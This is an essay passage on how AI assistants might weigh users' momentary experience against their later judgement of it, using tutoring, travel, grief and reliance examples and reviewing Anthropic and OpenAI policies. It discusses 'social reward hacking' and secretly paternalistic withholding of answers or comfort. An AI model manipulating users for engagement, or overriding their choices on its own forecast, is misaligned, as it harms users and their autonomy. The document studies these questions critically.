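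Pride can also be mistaken. Suppose the assistant gives away every important step, leaves the student to do the final subtraction, and congratulates him on solving the problem. He may remember the evening just as proudly, but he is proud of something he didn't do. If he would think less of the evening after seeing the transcript, his pride is poor evidence that the lesson was good for him. The assistant should praise what he worked out himself, even if that was only one step.

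The hints could also help him live a life he values without making him happier or proud. Suppose he wants to be an engineer and will need algebra for years. He may forget this evening and never enjoy learning to rearrange equations. But the skill would help him achieve something he cares about, which gives a value-fulfilment theorist like Tiberius a reason to favour the hints. On Kauppinen's account, the struggle has narrative value to the extent that it contributes to that goal. One evening will usually contribute little, and it may contribute nothing if he already knows the method and is practising it for the tenth time.

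An aspiring engineer's ambition gives him a reason to learn algebra eventually, but it doesn't make every request for an answer a mistake. If he has a physics test the next morning, he might do better to get the algebra answer, study physics and return to the algebra at the weekend.

Now suppose he wants to be a chef, this is his last maths course and he only needs to pass. If the pass mark is 50 percent and he has been scoring about 47 in practice exams, the hints may still be worth it, even if he doesn't care about mathematics. In the Turkish trial, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored about five percentage points lower than pupils who had only their books, and a gap of that size could decide whether he passes. If he fails, he might also have to repeat the course and spend many more evenings on algebra.

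If he has been scoring about 70, the same five points wouldn't affect whether he passes. The hints may give him nothing he will enjoy, remember with pride or use in the life he wants. An objective list theorist could say that understanding algebra is good for him anyway. But half an hour of cooking would also give him knowledge and accomplishment, and he would enjoy it more. Unless algebra is much more valuable than cooking, its value doesn't justify making him spend the evening on it.

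In that case, his welfare doesn't justify making the tutoring difficult. The assistant can give him the answer with a short explanation, which he is free to ignore. If his school forbids handing in work done by an AI, that could be a reason to refuse. But the reason would be honesty and fairness to his classmates, and the assistant should say so instead of telling him that he will be grateful one day.

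## Ways to give weight to both selves

A developer may accept that how people feel and how they judge their lives both matter to their welfare. The assistant still has to decide what to do when the two disagree, as when a painful question about a breakup makes the woman's year worse but she is glad it was asked. Five rules for such cases seem fairly natural, and a small example shows where each one fails.

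### Improving one score at no cost to the other

Under the most cautious rule, an assistant may improve a person's experience or their later evaluation of it only if the other gets no worse. This is like what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits someone and harms nobody, except that the gain and the possible loss both fall on one person.

Suppose a man asks an assistant to plan four days in Lisbon. He would enjoy a certain concert equally on any evening, so the assistant books it for the last night, because a trip that ends well leaves a better memory. Saturday afternoon is harder. Three hours in a garden would feel like +3 an hour, for a total of 9, and he would later rate the afternoon 5 out of 10. Two hours queuing for a famous tower at −1 an hour and an hour at the top at +4 would total only 2, but he would later rate that afternoon 8. Switching from the garden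 to the tower would make the afternoon less pleasant, and switching from the tower to the garden would leave him with a worse memory. If the assistant may only make changes that leave neither self worse off, he gets whichever one it happened to put in the draft plan.

To follow the rule strictly, the assistant would also have to be certain that neither score would fall. Any suggestion might disappoint him, so the assistant could hardly suggest anything. A looser version, under which neither score should fall on average, would still cover the easy gains, such as moving the concert, but it wouldn't help when raising one score means lowering the other.

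### A floor under suffering

At the 2022 conference on wellbeing research, Kahneman said he had always thought that social policy should aim to reduce misery rather than increase happiness. He distrusted the word "happiness", which he thought was partly a habit of language, just as people talk about length and not shortness. He also thought that the popular programme for raising happiness taught people to feel better about their circumstances without improving them. The conference had persuaded him that researchers who talk about happiness can care about misery too, but he did not retract his view that reducing misery should come first.

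An assistant could relieve severe suffering first and, once the person is above some minimum level of well-being, go by how they will evaluate the outcome. The first half of this rule adapts a proposal Kahneman made for governments, but the second half isn't his. The combination is attractive because most things people value involve some discomfort, while the thought that they may one day approve is little help to someone in agony.

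A retired firefighter might want to write about a fire that killed a colleague, and ask an assistant to interview him. Most of the questions leave him at −3 on a scale from −10 to 10, but he thinks the book is worth it, so the assistant continues. Then a question about the stairwell makes him panic, and he drops to −8. If the floor is −6, the assistant should stop the interview and help him calm down.

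The assistant can apply this rule only if it can tell −3 from −8, and he may type much the same words in both states. The floor also ignores duration. Five minutes at −7 (about −0.6 point-hours) would trigger it, but three hours at −5 (−15 point-hours) would not. He may also have known that the stairwell chapter would be terrible to write and decided to write it anyway, in which case the assistant would be overruling him at the point he cares about most.

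A floor that counts only present suffering can also increase suffering overall. If a few drinks would calm him tonight but make his nightmares worse for a week, the assistant shouldn't recommend them. A developer could make the rule count expected future suffering too, but then the assistant would have to rely on a forecast again, and the rule would lose much of its simplicity.

### Following a standard the user sets in advance

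An assistant could let the user choose which self it serves. For example, a woman about to move to Madrid might tell her assistant on Sunday to answer only in Spanish for a month, even if she begs for English. If she is tired on Wednesday and begs for English, the assistant would still reply in Spanish. Another user might say that he wants his evenings to be pleasant and doesn't care what he learns, and the assistant would follow that preference.

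The assistant has to remember the instruction and work out which later requests it was meant to exclude. She surely didn't mean to exclude a request for English on Wednesday because she can't understand a letter from a hospital. It is harder to explain why her instruction on Sunday should override her request on Wednesday at all. She based the instruction on a prediction of how the month would feel, and people often get such predictions wrong. By the third week she may also have learned that she picks up more Spanish when someone explains the grammar in English. Her new request would then be better informed than the old one, and an assistant that stuck to the old one would serve neither her experience nor her considered judgement.

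Most users never state a standard, and the woman who writes at one in the morning hasn't either. It would be unreasonable for an assistant to make her choose a theory of welfare before offering her sympathy.

### Letting stakes and time scale decide

Another rule is to go by experience when a choice is small and soon over, and by evaluation when it is large or permanent. This roughly fits what Kahneman said in 2022, that he preferred good experiences in the short term but that people make long-term decisions by a different standard.

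An assistant might help a man who has a weekend to clear his late mother's flat. When it suggests which room to start with, when to take breaks and what music to play, it considers only how the weekend will feel. He then wants to throw out a box of her letters because reading them hurts. He couldn't get them back once they were gone, so the assistant gives more weight to what he may think in ten years and suggests storing the box unopened.

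This is sensible advice, but the assistant has to know which choices are important, and that often becomes clear only later. He might find the letters dull and miss a tin of recipe cards that he threw away without a thought. Small choices can also matter because they add up, as when an assistant picks what someone does every evening for years.

A long time scale isn't in itself a reason to favour evaluation, either. If he keeps so much of his mother's furniture that he spends ten years squeezing past it, the harm is almost entirely in how his days feel. The rule works for the letters because the choice is irreversible and he might come to value them. An assistant can't replace that reasoning with an appeal to "stakes", because it has to decide what is at stake for the person before it can measure how much.

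### Weighting two scores that share no unit

A developer who wants a single number could score each option for each self and average the two scores. Suppose a man is deciding whether to spend three hours at a food bank every Saturday for twelve weeks. He would find the work slightly unpleasant, rating those hours −1, and would rate the same hours at home +1, but in spring he would be glad he had gone.

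| Option | Average feeling | Total over 36 hours | Evaluation in spring (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food bank | −1 | −36 | 8 |
| Home | +1 | +36 | 5 |

If the developer averages the total feeling with the evaluation, home wins by 20.5 to −14. If the developer uses the average feeling instead, the food bank wins by 3.5 to 3. The man's winter is the same in both cases, but the result changes because the averages are much smaller in magnitude than the totals. The scales don't show how many hours of mild displeasure equal one point of satisfaction.

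Rescaling each measure so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1 is an obvious but unreliable repair. When the two selves disagree about two options, each option gets a 1 and a 0, so equal weights always produce a tie and unequal weights always favour the self with more weight, however much the other loses. Adding a third option can break the tie even if he would never choose it. Suppose he could also work overtime at −3, which he would rate 5 in spring. Its total of −108 becomes the new 0 for feeling, which raises the food bank's score for feeling from 0 to 0.5, so the food bank now beats staying at home.

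The assistant could ask him how many point-hours a point of evaluation is worth. The food bank loses him 72 point-hours and gains him three points of evaluation, so it is worthwhile if he values a point of evaluation at more than 24 point-hours. He can at least see what he is deciding. But he has to answer by looking ahead and judging, so his evaluating self decides how much both are worth. As the puzzle of the painful injections shows, the weight people give an unpleasant experience when deciding may also bear little relation to how it feels. There is some double counting too, since he may be glad in spring partly because the gladness is pleasant.

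### Whose forecast, and whose choice

Each of these rules can lead an assistant to withhold comfort or an answer because it predicts the user will later approve. The assistant then substitutes its forecast for the user's choice, which is the usual complaint against paternalism. The forecast may be wrong, and even a reliable one doesn't give the assistant permission to act on it.

How serious the complaint is depends on what the assistant does with its forecast. If it tells the Spanish learner that she will probably be glad to have kept going, and then answers in whichever language she wants, it has only given advice. If it refuses to switch languages, she at least knows and can use another assistant. The worst case is when the assistant acts on its forecast secretly, like a doctor who prolongs a colonoscopy without telling the patient. For example, someone might ask for sympathy and get a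 slightly cooler reply because a developer calculated that cooler replies do more good in the long run.

Defenders can reply that the user may have consented beforehand and can easily override the assistant. In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose such a design for AI journaling apps. The software adapts its help to the user's state, but only through proposals that users can accept, defer or reject, and any interpretation of users' lives comes from the users themselves. The paper draws on Aristotle's sailor, who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. He acts under pressure but still voluntarily, because he chooses to do it for the sake of a higher aim. Similarly, Kim and colleagues think software may help people at emotionally difficult moments as long as they keep their own judgement. Their evidence is an analysis of six apps and a survey of users' opinions, which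 doesn't show that people who keep this control end up better off.

An override also has to be neither too easy nor too hard to use. If the Spanish learner can switch to English with one word, she will do it every time she is tired, and her instruction on Sunday will have achieved little. But having to argue for ten minutes would make switching too hard. She could also decide on Sunday how hard it should be, for example by asking the assistant to wait two minutes and then do as she says. She could then still change her mind, and she would have set both the rule and the exception herself.

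### When the assistant has shaped the wish

A user's consent protects her less if the assistant helped shape what she wants. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) centres on this problem. Alignment researchers have often assumed, for convenience, that people's goals are fixed before they meet the system. Kirk and colleagues argue that in a long relationship, the system can change both what people want and how they judge whether they are getting it. Socioaffective alignment means making a system's behaviour good for its user while taking this influence into account. In one kind of failure, which they call "social reward hacking", an AI uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being, which can happen without anyone intending it.

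They ask whether an AI companion should cater to a user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit. They also ask how to discount present against long-term well-being, but don't propose a rate. They compare the dilemma to the conflict between pleasure and meaning. A discount rate couldn't settle that conflict, because it wouldn't show whether pride counts for anything beyond how it feels.

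Their own standard comes from a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection with others). This is closer to an objective list of goods than to either self's verdict. They suggest that an assistant could protect competence by putting small obstacles in the way of its own help, so that people don't lose the ability to manage without it. It could also use sound arguments to help a user change a habit, if the user seeks that help. This condition is a form of consent, but their own worry applies to it, because a persuasive companion may affect what its user seeks.

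An experiment on predicted hindsight shows how easily this can happen. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Some only imagined their futures, with guidance. Others talked to an AI avatar that had their voice and an aged version of their face, and that played them after 30 years of living with one of the options. People who met only one future self moved towards that self's choice more often than those who only imagined their futures. When people met a future self for each option, they moved in both directions. Adding a third avatar, based on a life the system invented from the person's goals, led more people to adopt that new option.

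Participants could easily ignore the avatars but were still influenced by them. They said they valued the avatars' accounts of satisfaction, achievement and purpose more than emotional connection or realistic looks. An assistant that says "you'll be glad you did this" is therefore using an effective kind of persuasion, and it may help bring about the choice it claims only to respect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the avatars simulations, not prophecies, and the experiment can't show whether anyone chose well, because the 30 years haven't passed yet.

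Showing people both futures removes the one-sidedness, though both may be made up. A company could also ask users what they want from an assistant before they have used it much, and show them that answer whenever it asks again. If the Spanish learner's goals have shifted far towards whatever keeps her in the app, she might notice. But people's goals also change for good reasons, so a difference between the answers is only a reason to ask why they changed.

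### What developers say they aim at

Anthropic and OpenAI have published long descriptions of how they want their assistants to treat users. Both admit that their models don't always behave as described, so the documents are evidence of what the companies intend.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says Claude should give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest. This favours neither self, because a hedonist could understand flourishing as good feeling over many years, and Tiberius could understand it as success in what the person values. The passage does not allow Claude to serve the next few minutes at the expense of everything else, but otherwise leaves the weighting open.

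Anthropic is more definite about reliance, accepting the forms that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve their skills. This standard favours evaluation and is closer to Sumner's informed judgement than to a memory of how something felt. It doesn't settle how much the person should know when they reflect, or how much their endorsement should count if months of conversation with Claude have influenced it.

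Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations "feeling better off". That could mean their mood has improved, which is a single measurement of instant utility, or that they judge they have benefited. Someone who has had a hard but useful conversation might judge that they benefited without being in a better mood. People can also be wrong about having benefited, as the Turkish pupils were about their AI tutor.

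OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. This is close to decision utility, because it takes the user's purpose as given. If the student came for the answer, giving him the answer is a success. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But the remembering self decides what to repeat, and the students in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the longer pain. People can also return out of loneliness or habit.

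OpenAI published the post a few months after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. In it, the company promised to get better at measuring long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Liking an answer is already an evaluation, so this change doesn't necessarily move from the experiencing self to the remembering self. OpenAI could be replacing that evaluation with a later one or with a record of what happened to the user, and it doesn't specify which.

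When someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask questions and help weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. This lets the user choose the standard for the decision, though someone who wanted a plain opinion might find it paternalistic too. The company's final test is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. An onlooker's judgement like this could differ from both the user's feelings and their own verdict.

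Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. It may consider people's long-term goals, but it must not pursue goals they haven't stated or implied. These rules favour what the user chooses now over what they may later be glad of, and leave open what "best interests" consist of.

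There is an exception when a developer, meaning a company or school that builds an app on the model, has given other instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to act as an algebra tutor that gives only hints. The model should keep giving hints even if the student orders it to ignore this and solve the problem. But when two instructions from the same user conflict, the model normally follows the later one. On a plain reading, then, the Spanish learner can't hold herself to Spanish the way a school can hold a student to hints, because Wednesday's request overrides Sunday's. She would need an app whose developer had built in a strict mode.

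OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The effect of this aim depends on who decides what is beneficial. If a user enjoys an hour of idle chat but later calls it a waste of time, a hedonist would count the hour as a benefit unless it crowded out something better, while someone who goes by the user's later evaluation would not.

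Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance can give different results. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec about avoiding behaviour that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and neither users nor developers can override it. Suppose a widower talks to an assistant every evening, has thought about it carefully and is content to depend on it. Anthropic would want Claude to show that it cares about his having other people in his life, but his reliance could still pass Anthropic's test, which is whether he would endorse it on reflection. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant still should not encourage his reliance, even with his considered approval.
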